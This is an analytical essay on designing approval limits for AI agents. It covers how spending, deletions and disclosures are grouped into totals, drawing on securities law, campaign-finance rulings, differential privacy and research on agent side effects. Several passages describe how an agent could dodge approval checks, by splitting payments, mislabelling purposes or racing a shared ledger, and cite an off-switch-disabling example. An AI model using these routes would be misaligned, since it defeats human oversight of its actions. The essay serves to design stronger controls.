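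Critics objected that a 30-day gap makes it easy to split an offering, and that advertising for one offering can attract interest in a private one soon afterwards. The SEC accepted part of the first objection. One popular exemption allows up to 35 buyers who don't meet its standard of wealth or expertise, and with only a 30-day gap, a company could have sold to 35 more such buyers every month or so. The SEC therefore capped the total at 35 across all of a company's offerings under that exemption in any 90 days. It also denied the protection of Rule 152 to any plan or scheme to evade registration, so purpose matters again in the worst cases.

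The general principle would not help a company with an approval limit. It works in securities law because many conditions for an exemption concern each sale, such as how the company found the buyer. An approval limit concerns a total, and the whole migration got through because each payment was checked by itself. When securities law limits the amount raised, it adds up offerings over time. A company that uses the crowdfunding exemption, for instance, can raise at most $5 million in any 12 months.

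The 30-day period is easier to apply to an agent's approval limit, but it is open to the same objection. If payments more than 30 days apart never counted together, an agent could pay $4,900 towards one project every 31 days and spend $58,800 in a year without asking for approval. The SEC could accept some splitting in exchange for a rule that companies can follow without a lawyer's opinion. A company with an approval limit might make the same choice if its projects are short.

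### Whether other signs can replace a stated purpose

A limit that depends on stated purpose is weakest when somebody has a reason to avoid it, because the stated purpose often comes from the party the limit is supposed to restrain. The agent writes the plan and may choose the project number. An employee in a hurry may word the instructions so that no single task looks large, and even an honest agent can describe P6 as maintenance.

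Defenders of grouping by purpose can reply that courts and regulators infer people's purposes from timing, function and the way the parts fit together, and seldom rely on what people say about them. A company could infer purpose from its payment records in the same way.

The table of SEC factors shows the weakness of this reply. If we remove the plan and the purpose, which depend most on somebody's account, the catering (P4) satisfies two of the remaining three factors and the removal of the old hardware (P6) only one, so the catering looks more like part of the migration. An agent could also change some of these results by waiting a day or choosing another supplier.

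Evidence from outside the agent is better. The invoice for P6 might give the serial numbers of the old servers, and the contract for P3 might name the new ones. The supplier writes these documents, usually without knowing about the company's approval limit. They show how the purchases function together, which was also the European court's test. Some invoices lack these details, and a supplier who wants to help the agent avoid an approval request could leave them out.

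The company could use both kinds of evidence. It could count a payment towards the migration if either the agent's description or the outside documents connect it to the migration, and require a person's agreement to remove it. An agent that mislabels P6 would then still have to ask for approval if the invoice mentions the old servers. The drawback is that a careless label or a vague invoice can add an unrelated payment to the total, and somebody has to spend time removing it.

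## Grouping by counterparty and by resource

The *counterparty* is whoever receives the agent's payment, message or data. The *resource* is whatever the agent uses or changes, such as an account, budget, database, machine or credential (a password or key that gives access to a service). A payment record includes the payee and the account, so a company can group payments by either without relying on the agent's description of its work.

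| Grouping key | Totals for the week | Payments that need a request |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A $7,500, B $1,900, C $1,200, D $1,600 | P5 |
| Budget | Engineering $7,800, Finance $2,800, Operations $1,600 | P3, P4 |
| The migration itself | $8,200 | P3, P6 |

### Adding up by recipient

By Monday evening, supplier A has received $4,700. P3 and P4 go to other suppliers, so A's total doesn't change until Wednesday, when the support renewal would take it to $7,500. The agent therefore asks for approval only once that week, for a purchase unrelated to the migration. P3 and P6 go to suppliers B and D, so the rule never adds them to the rest of the project.

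Grouping by counterparty works better when the principal is worried about the recipient. Suppose an agent may send an outside firm up to 1,000 customer records without approval, and it has already sent two batches of 400. A third batch of 400 would bring the total to 1,200, so the agent asks first. The time between batches matters little, because the firm would still have the earlier records when the third batch arrived. The agent's reasons for sending the records also matter little, since the firm could misuse them regardless. But if a later batch repeats some records, the total overstates how many the firm has.

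### One recipient or several

Names don't reliably identify the recipient. If Supplier A billed the company for support through a subsidiary, P5 would belong to a different group, A's total would stay at $4,700, and the agent would not ask for approval. The same thing would happen if the purchasing records listed A under two spellings.

Giving each supplier a single number solves the problem of different spellings, but common ownership is harder to detect, and the company also has to decide whether it matters. If the company is worried about depending on A, it should count the subsidiary as part of A. If it is worried about fraudsters who send invoices with false bank details, it should treat each new bank account as a new recipient, even when the name on the invoice is familiar.

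The opposite problem is one name covering many recipients. If the agent bought everything through one online marketplace, the marketplace would appear six times in the bank's records. Its total would reach $12,200, and the agent would ask at P3, P4, P5 and P6, as it would with a single total for all payments. A payment processor that collects money for many sellers has the same effect. The company could use the seller's name from each order instead, but a seller may have several shops on the same marketplace, so one recipient could again appear under several names. Lists of allowed payees also depend on getting these names right.

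### Limits on political donations

US law on political donations has rules for both problems, and the Supreme Court has heard a long argument about donors who spread money over many recipients. *McCutcheon v. Federal Election Commission* (Roberts, 2014) lists the limits for the 2013–2014 election cycle. A person could give a candidate $2,600 per election, or $5,200 for the primary and general elections together. The yearly limits were $32,400 for a national party committee, $10,000 for a state or local party committee and $5,000 for a political action committee (PAC), a group that raises money to influence elections.

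These *base limits* group donations by recipient. A second set, the *aggregate limits*, capped one person's total donations to all recipients over the two years at $48,600 for candidates and $74,600 for committees, or $123,200 in all.

Two further rules deal with who counts as the recipient. If a donor gives to a party committee but directs the money to a particular candidate, it counts towards the limit for that candidate. A donor also may not create or control several affiliated committees, which would otherwise be an easy way to give to one recipient under several names.

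Shaun McCutcheon, a donor, gave a total of $33,088 to 16 candidates in the 2011–2012 cycle, staying within the base limit for each. He wanted to give $1,776 to each of 12 more, but the aggregate limit prevented him. Under the 2013–2014 limits, a donor could give the full $5,200 to only nine candidates.

The government defended the aggregate limits as a way to stop donors from getting around the base limits. A lower court had agreed, and imagined a donor who gives the maximum to nearly 50 committees. Those committees all transfer the money to the same other committee, which spends it in coordination with a single candidate. If the 50 original recipients were PACs, the donor could move $250,000 in a year this way, although the donor may give the candidate only $5,200 directly.

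Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented with three colleagues, predicted that donors would use such routes to channel millions of dollars to parties and individual candidates, according to SCOTUSblog. A donor could easily reach such sums under the base limits. Over two years, a donor could give $194,400 to one party's three national committees and $1 million to its 50 state committees without exceeding the limit for any recipient. The total is $1,194,400, before counting $5,200 for each of the party's candidates.

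Roberts wrote for four of the five justices who struck down the aggregate limits. The fifth, Clarence Thomas, wanted to overrule *Buckley v. Valeo*, the 1976 decision that had upheld both kinds of limit. According to the court's official summary in *McCutcheon v. FEC* (Roberts, 2014), Roberts replied to the circumvention argument that the government's scenarios were either already illegal or implausible. Since 1976, Congress had limited donations to committees and banned affiliated ones. The election regulator had also barred a candidate's donors from giving to a committee if they know that a substantial part of the money will go to the same candidate.

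Roberts also argued that most recipients keep and spend the money they receive, so limiting every donor was a disproportionate response to the few transfers that might cause trouble. Congress could instead restrict transfers between committees or tighten the rule on directed donations. Once donors reached the aggregate limit, they could not give another candidate anything, although Congress had judged that a donation of up to $2,600 carried no serious risk of corruption.

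The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as corruption and partly about how recipients would behave without the aggregate limits. Roberts relied on how they had behaved while the limits were in force, which is weak evidence of what they would do afterwards. But he had good reason to doubt that the lower court's scenario would be common, because it needed dozens of committees to cooperate for one donor's benefit. In June 2026 the Supreme Court also struck down limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates, again because the government had narrower ways to prevent circumvention. That ruling makes the last step of the scenario easier if the final committee belongs to a party.

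Much of Roberts's case against a second total does not apply to an approval limit, because an agent has no constitutional right to spend its company's money and can still spend past the limit if it gets approval. With a second limit of $10,000 a week across all suppliers, the agent would ask for approval at P6 as well as P5, but still not at P3.

The disagreement about transfers still matters. Suppliers pass money on more routinely than political committees do, because many suppliers are resellers or use subcontractors. If supplier B hires A to do the data transfer, A receives some of P3. The company could adapt the rule on directed donations by counting a payment towards A's total whenever the contract or invoice names A as the firm that will do the work.

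The government also argued that the size of one large cheque to a politician creates an opportunity for corruption, even when the money will be divided among many candidates and committees and each share is within its base limit. Roberts rejected this as too broad an idea of corruption. A company faces a similar question when an agent pays 40 invoices in one bank transfer. If the company counts the transfer as a payment to the bank, its supplier totals will leave out all 40 invoices, so the company has to read the list of invoices behind the transfer.

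### Adding up by budget or account

Grouping by budget works better for the migration. The engineering total would reach $6,600 at P3, so the agent asks for approval on Tuesday morning, as the principal wants. An hour later it asks again, this time for the catering, because the catering is charged to the same budget. It never asks about P6, which is charged to the operations budget.

This result depends on which budget each payment is charged to, which is partly a matter of labeling. If an employee charged P3 to operations, the engineering total would first pass $5,000 at P4, and the only request that week would be about the catering. The bank account a payment came from is harder to relabel, because the bank records the money leaving it. The bank's records also include payments by different teams and agents from the same account, so nobody has to combine their separate records.

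A total for an account still covers only the payments that somebody records. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a trusted service that makes payments at agents' request and keeps a journal of them. In one simulation, the service handled the same payments in two runs, but the provider took $2 in one run and $3 in the other because one payment bypassed the service. No check on the service's records could have revealed the difference. A company that relies on such a total must therefore know every credential that can move the money.

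### Table, database or server

Resources often contain other resources. A server may hold several databases, each database has tables, and each table has records. A limit on deletions gives very different results depending on whether the company adds them up by table, database or server.

Suppose an agent may delete up to 1,000 records without approval, and an employee tells it to remove customers who have been inactive for years. The agent plans to delete 600 customer records, 700 orders and 500 support messages, with one call for each table. If the company counts deletions by table, no total exceeds 1,000 and the agent never asks for approval. If it counts by database, the second call would bring the total to 1,300, so the agent asks before deleting the orders.

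Counting by server groups too much together if the agent also clears 5,000 temporary records each night from another database on the same server. The agent then asks for approval every night to delete records that nobody wants, and the request about the orders looks much like the others.

The database is the best level in this example because a customer's history is spread over its tables. It is also practical for a company that backs up each database as a whole, since the company would have to restore the whole database after a mistake. For documents, the possible levels are a file, a folder and a server. A limit per file is especially easy to get around without requesting approval, because an agent that can create files can start a new group with each one. A limit per server is harder to get around because an agent usually needs somebody's permission to rent another server.

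Resources, like suppliers, can have several names. An agent may reach one table through its full name, a shortened name or a saved query. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), which proposes rules for agents that change shared data, gives each resource that an agent must lock a single identifier, however anyone spells or describes it. Under those rules, if a service cannot identify the parts of an area separately, the whole area counts as one resource. A company could likewise count a deletion command as acting on the whole database when its software cannot identify which tables the command affects.

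### Limits that several agents share

Agents often share a budget. In Zhou and Zhang's example of a one-item purchase, two agents each kept to their own limit of one item and together bought two. The agents need one shared total instead of separate limits, but a badly timed check can still fail. Suppose the engineering total is $4,700 and two agents each want to spend $200.

1. The first agent reads the total and calculates that its payment would bring it to $4,900.
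2. The second agent reads the total before the first has paid, and gets the same result.
3. Both agents pay. The total is now $5,100, and neither has asked for approval.

*Global Coherence* (2026) presents this as a general result about any budget that two or more agents share. Two agents can each make a payment that is valid given what has been spent so far, but the payments together can exceed the budget. For example, if the budget is 10, each agent could spend 6, for a total of 12. Making each agent check its own spending more carefully doesn't help, because neither agent's records contain the total. The two remedies are to check the total in one shared ledger or to give each agent a fixed share of the budget.

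#### A shared ledger

The ledger has to check and reserve the amount in one indivisible step, as Zhou and Zhang propose. *Pollard* (2026), a design for controlling and replaying agents' actions, gives the condition for a new call as

B + R + e ≤ L,

where B is the amount already spent, R is the total of open reservations, e is the estimated cost of the new call and L is the limit. If the condition holds, the ledger adds e to R in the same step. When the call finishes, the ledger removes the reservation and adds the actual cost to B.

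In the example, the first agent reserves $200, which brings B + R to $4,900. The second agent asks for approval because its payment would bring the sum to $5,100. The condition must hold for every limit that covers the call, so a company could check deletions both by table and by database.

#### Fixed shares

A company that uses fixed shares divides the limit in advance. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that does this and controls which tools an agent can use at each step. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's. An agent with $5,000 that hands over $3,000 keeps $2,000, so the two cannot spend the same money twice. An agent with a limited allowance also cannot hand over an unlimited one.

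Small errors can make this arithmetic fail. Version 0.0.3 of the library accepted negative amounts, so an agent that handed over −$1,000 would have ended up with $6,000. It also let agents continue after they had used up their dollar budget. Sikaroudi fixed both errors in the next version. His experiments tested whether agents got a customer's explicit "yes" before changing a booking, not how well the budgets work. The library has no price data for AI models, so it relies on the developer's program to report dollar amounts.

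Fixed shares keep the combined spending within the limit even when the agents cannot contact each other. But one agent cannot use what another has left over. If two agents each have $2,500 of a $5,000 limit, the agent making P5, a payment of $2,800, has to ask for approval even if the other agent has spent nothing.

#### A test of both remedies

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) compared these arrangements by having three agents call one of Anthropic's models at the same time. Each call cost 0.023 cents, but the software reserved 0.031 cents because the exact cost could not be known in advance.

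| Arrangement | Budget | Calls that ran | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared total, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared total, checked and reserved in one step | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Three equal shares | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Three equal shares | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Without a lock, all three agents saw an untouched budget and spent from it, so they overspent in all 30 runs. None of the other arrangements exceeded its budget. Khan's settings made the runs nearly identical, so repeating them added little evidence, but the experiment clearly shows how the overspending happens.

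It also shows the drawbacks of the remedies. With equal shares of a 60-unit budget, each agent had 20 units but needed to reserve 31, so none could start. With the shared ledger, one call ran and left 37 units, enough to reserve for a second call. But the software had already refused the other agents because they tried while the first reservation was open. Under an approval limit, those refusals would have been requests for approval, and one of them would have been unnecessary.

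An agent that pays an invoice can reserve the exact amount. Charges for a model or another metered service are harder to predict. Khan's default method reserved about six times the actual cost on average, with a median of about two and a half times. A company using such a method would get approval requests long before its actual spending came near the limit.

Waiting for the actual cost is also a poor solution. Khan tested five existing ways of limiting an agent, and with each of them the agent exceeded a small budget in all 30 runs. Three capped the number of steps or turns, which doesn't determine the cost. The other two tracked money but checked it only after each call had finished, so they couldn't stop the call that broke the budget.

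### Lost replies and retries

A reservation can still fail if the software releases it too early. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes two agents with a grant for two payments, one each. The second agent makes its payment. The first sends its payment too, but the reply gets lost. The controlling program marks the first agent as failed and returns its share to the common pool, and the second agent spends it. Then the first agent's payment goes through. The agents have made three payments under a grant for two, although each calculation looked correct at the time.

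Zhu and Wang therefore keep the amount reserved while the outcome is unknown. The software can release it only with proof that the payment did not happen and no longer can. If nobody can ever establish what happened, the company writes the amount off. At every moment, the ledger must satisfy

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

"In transit" means on its way from one agent to another, "quarantined" means the outcome is uncertain, and "forfeited" means written off. The units can be dollars, but Zhu and Wang also mention 20 changes to a live system and 100 paid calls to a service.

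The same bookkeeping prevents double counting when agents combine their work. If two agents pass their results to a third and both refer to the same unspent $500, the third agent has $500 available, not $1,000. Zhu and Wang also prove that agents that have lost contact risk overspending if they all keep spending from one undivided amount. They can all continue safely only if each has a fixed share.

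*Pollard* handles lost agents differently by making each reservation expire, so an agent that disappears doesn't tie up money forever. If the agent finishes its payment after the reservation expires, the system reports the spending separately, because the system's guarantee no longer covers it. Expiry suits a system that would otherwise stop working. For an approval limit, holding the reservation is usually better, since the worst result is an unnecessary approval request, and the person who receives it can check whether the old payment went through.

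A retry must keep the same identifier, or the ledger will reserve the same money twice. In *When AI Agents Commit*, the software derives the identifier from the planned step. If an agent repeats the step, it gets back its existing reservation, or the receipt if the step has already succeeded. If the agent changes the step after a timeout, it gets a new identifier, and both amounts count toward the limit while the old reservation stays open.

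Nandi and colleagues tested how their payment service handled repeated requests. They wrote five simple programs to stand in for agents, including one that tried once, one that kept retrying and one that also sent forged requests. Each program faced eight situations, such as a lost reply or a payment that stayed pending. Each program sent between 8 and 24 payment requests in total, but the service always told the provider to collect exactly eight payments, one per situation.

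Retrying was safe, but programs that only retried or checked the stored status never received the final outcome of any payment. Programs that had the service query the provider received it in six of the eight situations, and in the other two the payment was still pending. An agent that receives no reply should therefore ask what happened to the first request before it sends another.

The service can also reserve an allowance for a whole task before work starts. Suppose an agent has claimed $300 of a $500 budget for a trip, and the company then withdraws the agent's authority. The agent can make no new payments, but the $300 stays reserved because the agent may already have spent some of it, so other agents can use only the remaining $200. If nobody had claimed the $300, the service would have released it. Nandi and colleagues have not built a way to return the unspent part of a claimed allowance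 automatically, and their formal proofs don't cover the rules about money. All their main tests used a simulated payment provider.

### A catalogue of budget overruns

There is some evidence that agents overspend in practice. Khan collected reports from GitHub, a site where developers share software and report faults. He chose 21 projects that had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and either an option for limiting cost or a report of runaway spending. He searched for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", found 167 candidate reports, and kept 110.

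Khan counts 63 of these as confirmed overruns that users experienced. In another 28, a project's developers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken. Of the rest, 14 are requests for such a control and five are borderline. He sorted all 110 by main cause, so the figures below include reports in which nobody had overspent.

| Main cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
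| Costs that users could not see properly | 22 |
| Prompts that kept growing | 13 |
| Data storage that multiplied costs | 13 |
| No control for total spending | 12 |
| Work handed to several agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and similar content | 6 |

The exact numbers deserve little weight because a second person who sorted the reports by cause agreed only moderately with the first, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much more (0.84) on the type of report, such as an unfixed fault or a feature request.

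The catalogue cannot show how often agents overspend, because Khan looked for projects and reports in which something had gone wrong. It also leaves out products whose fault reports are private. As a partial check, he examined 20 popular agent projects without filtering for budget problems and found relevant reports in 12. One person did all the classification for this check and read only the title and first comment of most reports.

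Khan found no case in which somebody had prevented an overrun before any user paid for it, which is unsurprising because people have little reason to report an overrun that never happened. The catalogue is more useful as evidence that small charges can add up to a large bill without anyone intending to split it. One user of Claude Code reportedly spent $235 in four days because the program kept repeating the same step. A limit on each call would have done little to prevent this.

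A running total for the account could have caught the overspending, whatever its cause, but only if the limit was low enough. In the most serious case in the catalogue, one user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending. An agent with the $5,000 limit from the supplier example could have spent that much without asking for approval, so a company that uses one limit for both invoices and usage charges would need a lower limit or a separate total for usage.

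## Grouping by effect

A limit on an account's total covers the money that leaves the account, but agents also delete files, change records and send out data. Grouping by effect can cover all of these, because it adds up calls that contribute to the same change in the world.

Grouping by effect lets the company measure what the principal cares about directly, instead of using a date, supplier or account as a proxy. Suppose the principal wants to hear about any loss of more than 1,000 customer records. An agent could delete 600 records with a command, overwrite 300 with a faulty import, and make another 400 expire by changing a setting. A limit on delete commands would count only the first 600, while a limit on lost records would count all 1,300, so the agent would ask before changing the setting.

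The principal still has to name the change, because the accordion effect means an action's description can stretch from a bank transfer to its distant results. If the change is "the company's data leaves the old site", P1, P3 and P6 contribute to it by paying for the new servers, the data transfer and the removal of the old hardware. P2 pays for training, which moves no data, so grouping by effect leaves P2 out, although grouping by purpose includes it in the migration.

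### Predicting what a call will do

The software must apply an approval limit before a call runs, so it needs a description of what the call may do. Zhou and Zhang propose writing an *effect contract* for each tool operation. It would list the resources the operation may access, the data it may send, who may receive the data, and the changes it may make to outside systems. A program could compare these effects with the approved policy before it lets the call run. Zhou and Zhang suggest this for future research and haven't tested it.

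They explain the need for it with an email. A user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly, but then issues the agent a credential that grants a general permission to send mail. If the agent writes to Bob, the mail service finds a valid credential and delivers the message. The condition the system should have met is

E ⊆ P,

where E is the set of effects that the credentials and checks allow, and P is the set that the approved policy allows. For a limit on a total, the members of both sets have to be whole histories, since one more deletion may be acceptable after ten others but not after a thousand.

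The program may block permitted work if a contract lists effects that the tool can't produce, or miss unauthorised effects if the contract leaves some out. Under an approval limit, the first error makes the agent ask too often (over-escalation), and the second lets it exceed the limit without asking (a gap). Suppose a nightly clean-up tool usually deletes about 20 expired records but could delete all 10,000 in the database, and the limit is 1,000. If the contract is based on the worst case, the agent asks every night. If it is based on the usual case, the agent doesn't ask even when a wrong date makes every record look expired.

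In this example, the company can avoid both errors by having the tool count the matching records before it deletes any. An outside service's effects are harder to predict, because the company can't inspect its code and a call may send data onwards or schedule something for later. Zhou and Zhang suggest combining developers' descriptions, records of earlier calls and trial runs in a sandbox, and marking any effects that remain uncertain. The contracts also need updating, because a tool may start forwarding data to another firm while its name and inputs stay the same. Zhou and Zhang suggest comparing each new version's effects with the old ones.

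### When effects don't add up

An approval limit compares a total with a set amount. This works for payments, because two payments of $3,000 cost $6,000, but other effects don't add up this way. Suppose a company has closed an old system and keeps its data only in three backups, and the agent deletes all three, one at a time.

| Deletion | Copies left | Data lost by this deletion | Chance of losing the data within a year |
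|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| Second | 1 | None | 1 in 100 |
| Third | 0 | All of it | Certain |

If the software assesses each deletion as though the other two backups still existed, it rates all three as harmless and calculates a total effect of zero. This could happen when three agents each delete one backup at the same moment. If the software accounts for earlier deletions, it assigns the whole loss to the third, and the agent asks for approval before deleting the last backup.

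The last column shows a way for the agent to ask earlier. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, and the data is worth $1 million. The expected loss is then $1 with three copies, $100 with two and $10,000 with one. With a $5,000 limit on expected loss, the agent asks before the second deletion, while the company still has a spare. But one fire could destroy every copy in the same building, so the true risk may be much higher.

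The company could also give each deletion a fixed size of 0.4L. Two deletions then come to 0.8L and three to 1.2L, so the agent asks at the third. The size is right only for three copies, and no set of fixed sizes works for some arrangements. Suppose systems A and B have two backups each. The principal wants to approve the deletion of both copies of A or both copies of B, but not the deletion of one copy of each. If the sizes are a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂, the limit has to satisfy

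a₁ + a₂ > L and b₁ + b₂ > L,

so the four sizes add up to more than 2L. But it also has to satisfy

a₁ + b₁ ≤ L and a₂ + b₂ ≤ L,

so the four sizes add up to at most 2L, which is a contradiction. Separate totals for A and B solve the problem, provided that somebody knows which backups are copies of which system.

Small disclosures accumulate differently. Suppose an agent answers an outside firm's questions about an unnamed customer, one of 10,000. The agent first gives the customer's district, where 1 in 100 customers live, which leaves 100 candidates. It then gives the year of birth, which 1 in 50 customers share, leaving two. Finally it gives the customer's sex, which leaves one. None of these facts would identify the customer alone, but together they do, and any of the three would have completed the identification if the agent had given it last.

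These reductions multiply, so their logarithms add. In base 10, the three answers score 2, 1.7 and 0.3, and a total of 4 narrows 10,000 customers to one. With a limit of 3, which leaves about ten candidates, the agent would ask before giving the year of birth. The scores are accurate only if the facts are independent. For example, someone who knows that a customer is retired learns less from the year of birth. The firm may already know other facts about the customer, in which case it needs fewer answers than the agent's total suggests.

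### A theorem about accumulation

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, allows for a recipient who knows any number of other facts. It applies to statistics, such as the number of customers who complained in a month, and works by adding random noise to each answer. A query has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in only one unit's data, and any set S of possible answers,

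P(answer in S, given D) ≤ e^ε · P(answer in S, given D′).

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, so a recipient can't learn much about that person from one answer.

The total privacy loss from several queries is at most the sum of their individual losses. If the system draws fresh noise for each query, the probability of a sequence of answers is the product of each answer's probability given the earlier ones. Switching from D′ to D multiplies each of these probabilities by at most e^ε, so it multiplies the product for k answers by at most e^(kε). The total loss from k queries is therefore at most kε, even if the recipient chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. Fifty queries at ε = 0.1 have a total loss of at most 5, and since e⁵ is about 148, a series of nearly harmless answers may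 together reveal a great deal.

The true loss can be lower than the simple sum. If the system repeats a stored answer, for example, the recipient learns nothing new. Researchers have also proved tighter bounds that allow a small chance of a larger loss. For 1,000 queries with a loss of 0.01 each, the sum is 10, but allowing a one-in-a-million chance of a larger loss lowers the bound to about 1.8.

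A company could set an approval limit on such a total. The agent would add up ε and ask for approval before running a query that would take the total over L. As with customer records sent to an outside firm, the total shouldn't reset each month.

The theorem does not define what one "unit" of data is. Suppose a clinic publishes statistics about visits, and each statistic has a privacy loss of 0.1 for a single visit. One patient came 20 times in a year, including three times in one week.

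| Unit protected | Visits it covers | Largest privacy loss from one statistic | Largest change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visit | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| One week | 3 | 0.3 | 1.35 times |
| The whole patient | 20 | 2 | 7.4 times |

The figures follow from changing the database one visit at a time, since each change multiplies the probability by at most e^0.1. After 50 such statistics, the bound is 5 for a single visit but 100 for the patient, which guarantees almost nothing. The clinic could truthfully claim to limit what anyone can learn about each visit and still reveal who its regular patients are. So even when a theorem gives the rule for adding up effects, somebody has to choose what to protect.

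The theorem also applies only to answers with added noise. If the agent emails an exact record, ε has no finite value, and the company has to count records or facts instead.

### A total that comes late

In the six-payments example, moving the data out of the old site has cost $2,400 after P1 and $4,300 after P3. The agent first asks for approval at P6, when the total would reach $5,900. By then it is Friday, and the company has spent $2,300 on training, which this total doesn't include. When the company groups payments by purpose, the agent asks on Tuesday.

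The late request still has some value. The company can go back to the old hardware until somebody removes it, so the principal could delay P6 until the staff have checked the new copies. But the agent asks before this hard-to-reverse step only because P6 takes the total over the limit. If P6 had cost $600, the total would have been $4,900 and the agent would not have asked.

As with grouping by purpose, the agent would make the request earlier, on Monday, if its plan included P6 and it compared the planned total with the limit before making P1.

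### Change compared with what

Software measures a change by comparing the present state of the world with another state, called the *baseline*. Suppose an agent tidies a database of 10,000 customer records and needs approval to reduce it by more than 1,000. The agent deletes 90 records a day, while customers close 50 other accounts themselves.

| Baseline | Measured change | First request |
|---|---|---|
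| The database one day earlier | 140 each day | Never |
| Today's database if the agent had done nothing today | 90 each day | Never |
| The database at the start | 140 more each day | Day 8 |
| Today's database if the agent had never run | 90 more each day | Day 12 |

With either of the first two baselines, the software never detects the accumulated change, and the database would be empty in about ten weeks. The starting baseline captures that change but also includes changes made by customers. On day 8 the total is 1,120, of which the agent deleted only 720. The last baseline isolates the agent's share, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the agent. A log of deletions is a good substitute here. It would be less useful if the agent set prices, because the company would have to estimate how many customers left as a result.

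Researchers studied this choice for agents that learn by trial and error. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave an agent a reward for its task and subtracted a penalty for changing anything else:

reward − β · d(current state, baseline state),

where d measures the difference between the two states and β sets how much it matters. They tested several baselines in simulated worlds of a few squares.

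In one world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent was penalized according to how much the world changed from its starting state, so it took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. An agent with an approval limit could behave similarly. In the database example, it could delay requests by making it harder for customers to close their accounts.

A different problem appeared when the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. In most versions of the test, it then put the vase back, because the vase broke in the baseline and the penalty continued for as long as the vase was intact. A limit on net changes could similarly give an agent a reason to reverse useful work, or to add worthless records to offset the ones it had deleted.

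The baseline that avoided both problems, *stepwise inaction*, is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest step. Comparing the present with this baseline differs from comparing it with the previous state, because the belt keeps moving while the agent does nothing. Each change counts once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it later.

In the database example, this is the second baseline, under which the agent never asks for approval. A trained agent's penalties add up over the whole run, but an approval limit that checks each step separately doesn't add up the changes. If the company keeps a running total of the stepwise changes, the agent asks on day 12, and no one has to work out what would have happened if it hadn't run for those twelve days. If the company counts additions as well as deletions, adding worthless records increases the total.

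#### Effects that come later

Comparing one step at a time can also hide delayed effects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, describe an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. They measure an action's effect by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

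Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect under goal i if it took action a in state s, with later rewards counting slightly less. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing.

Suppose the only other goal is to stay switched on. With the discount from Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent that disables the switch at once can collect a reward of 250. An agent that waits one step can still disable it at the second, so it can collect 249. The penalty is the difference, 1, even though the agent would have lost all 250 if it had been shut down. A one-step comparison makes an act look almost harmless whenever the agent could do the same thing one step later.

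Both groups of researchers deal with this by simulating what would happen if the agent then did nothing. In Turner and colleagues' tests, the planning agents looked ahead nine steps. A version that didn't look ahead failed the off-switch test.

#### Measuring effects without listing them

Turner and colleagues chose the other goals at random, and in one test five were enough to make the agent avoid pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. Choosing goals at random is attractive for an approval limit because nobody has to list every possible effect in advance. But a random goal gives customer records no more weight than temporary files. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their measure and suggest learning from people which states matter most.

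They also show why a measure needs to reflect the size of a change. A test that checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. An approval limit based on this test would not register anything the agent did after its first irreversible act.

Even "doing nothing" can be a poor baseline. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving on a winding road and would crash if it did nothing. Spilling coffee in the car therefore carries no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets out Turner's measure but compares each action with a chosen baseline action, which need not be doing nothing. For the car, a sensible baseline would be following the road. An agent that runs a company's servers also needs a suitable baseline,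 because the servers might fail if it stopped.

These experiments give useful warnings but not a tool a company could install. Krakovna and colleagues' exact measure covers every pair of states in a small simulated world, and they say this isn't practical in larger ones. Their agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, which no company has for its customers.

### Environmental review in the United States

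Since the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) became law in 1970, US federal agencies have had to decide which effects to add together. Before an agency builds, funds or approves certain projects, it has to write an environmental impact statement. NEPA requires the agency to know about a project's harm when it decides, but doesn't require it to refuse a harmful project. An approval request has much the same purpose as an impact statement.

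*The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) describes the old rule on *cumulative impacts*. Agencies had to consider how their actions would affect the environment when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions. The White House Council on Environmental Quality required this from 1978 to 2020 and again from 2022 to 2024.

This rule deliberately counted changes that the agency didn't cause. Doing so was a mistake in the database example, where the agent asked early because customers had closed their accounts, but it makes sense when the harm depends on the overall level. Fish in a river die when total pollution is too high, whichever factory added the last of it. Likewise, if a fire has destroyed two of the company's three backups, the agent should ask before it deletes the third.

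#### When two projects are one

An agency could make a large project look harmless by assessing it in pieces, which lawyers call *segmentation*. The Supreme Court addressed one version of this problem in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), where it said that an agency must consider the consequences of several proposals together if they are before it at the same time and will have a combined effect on a region.

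Another test is whether each piece has *independent utility*, meaning it would be worth building even if nobody built the rest. Federal highway rules use this test and also require a section of road to have logical end points and leave alternatives open. Kranz and Perls note that a federal appeals court applied an independent-utility requirement to permits in 2022.

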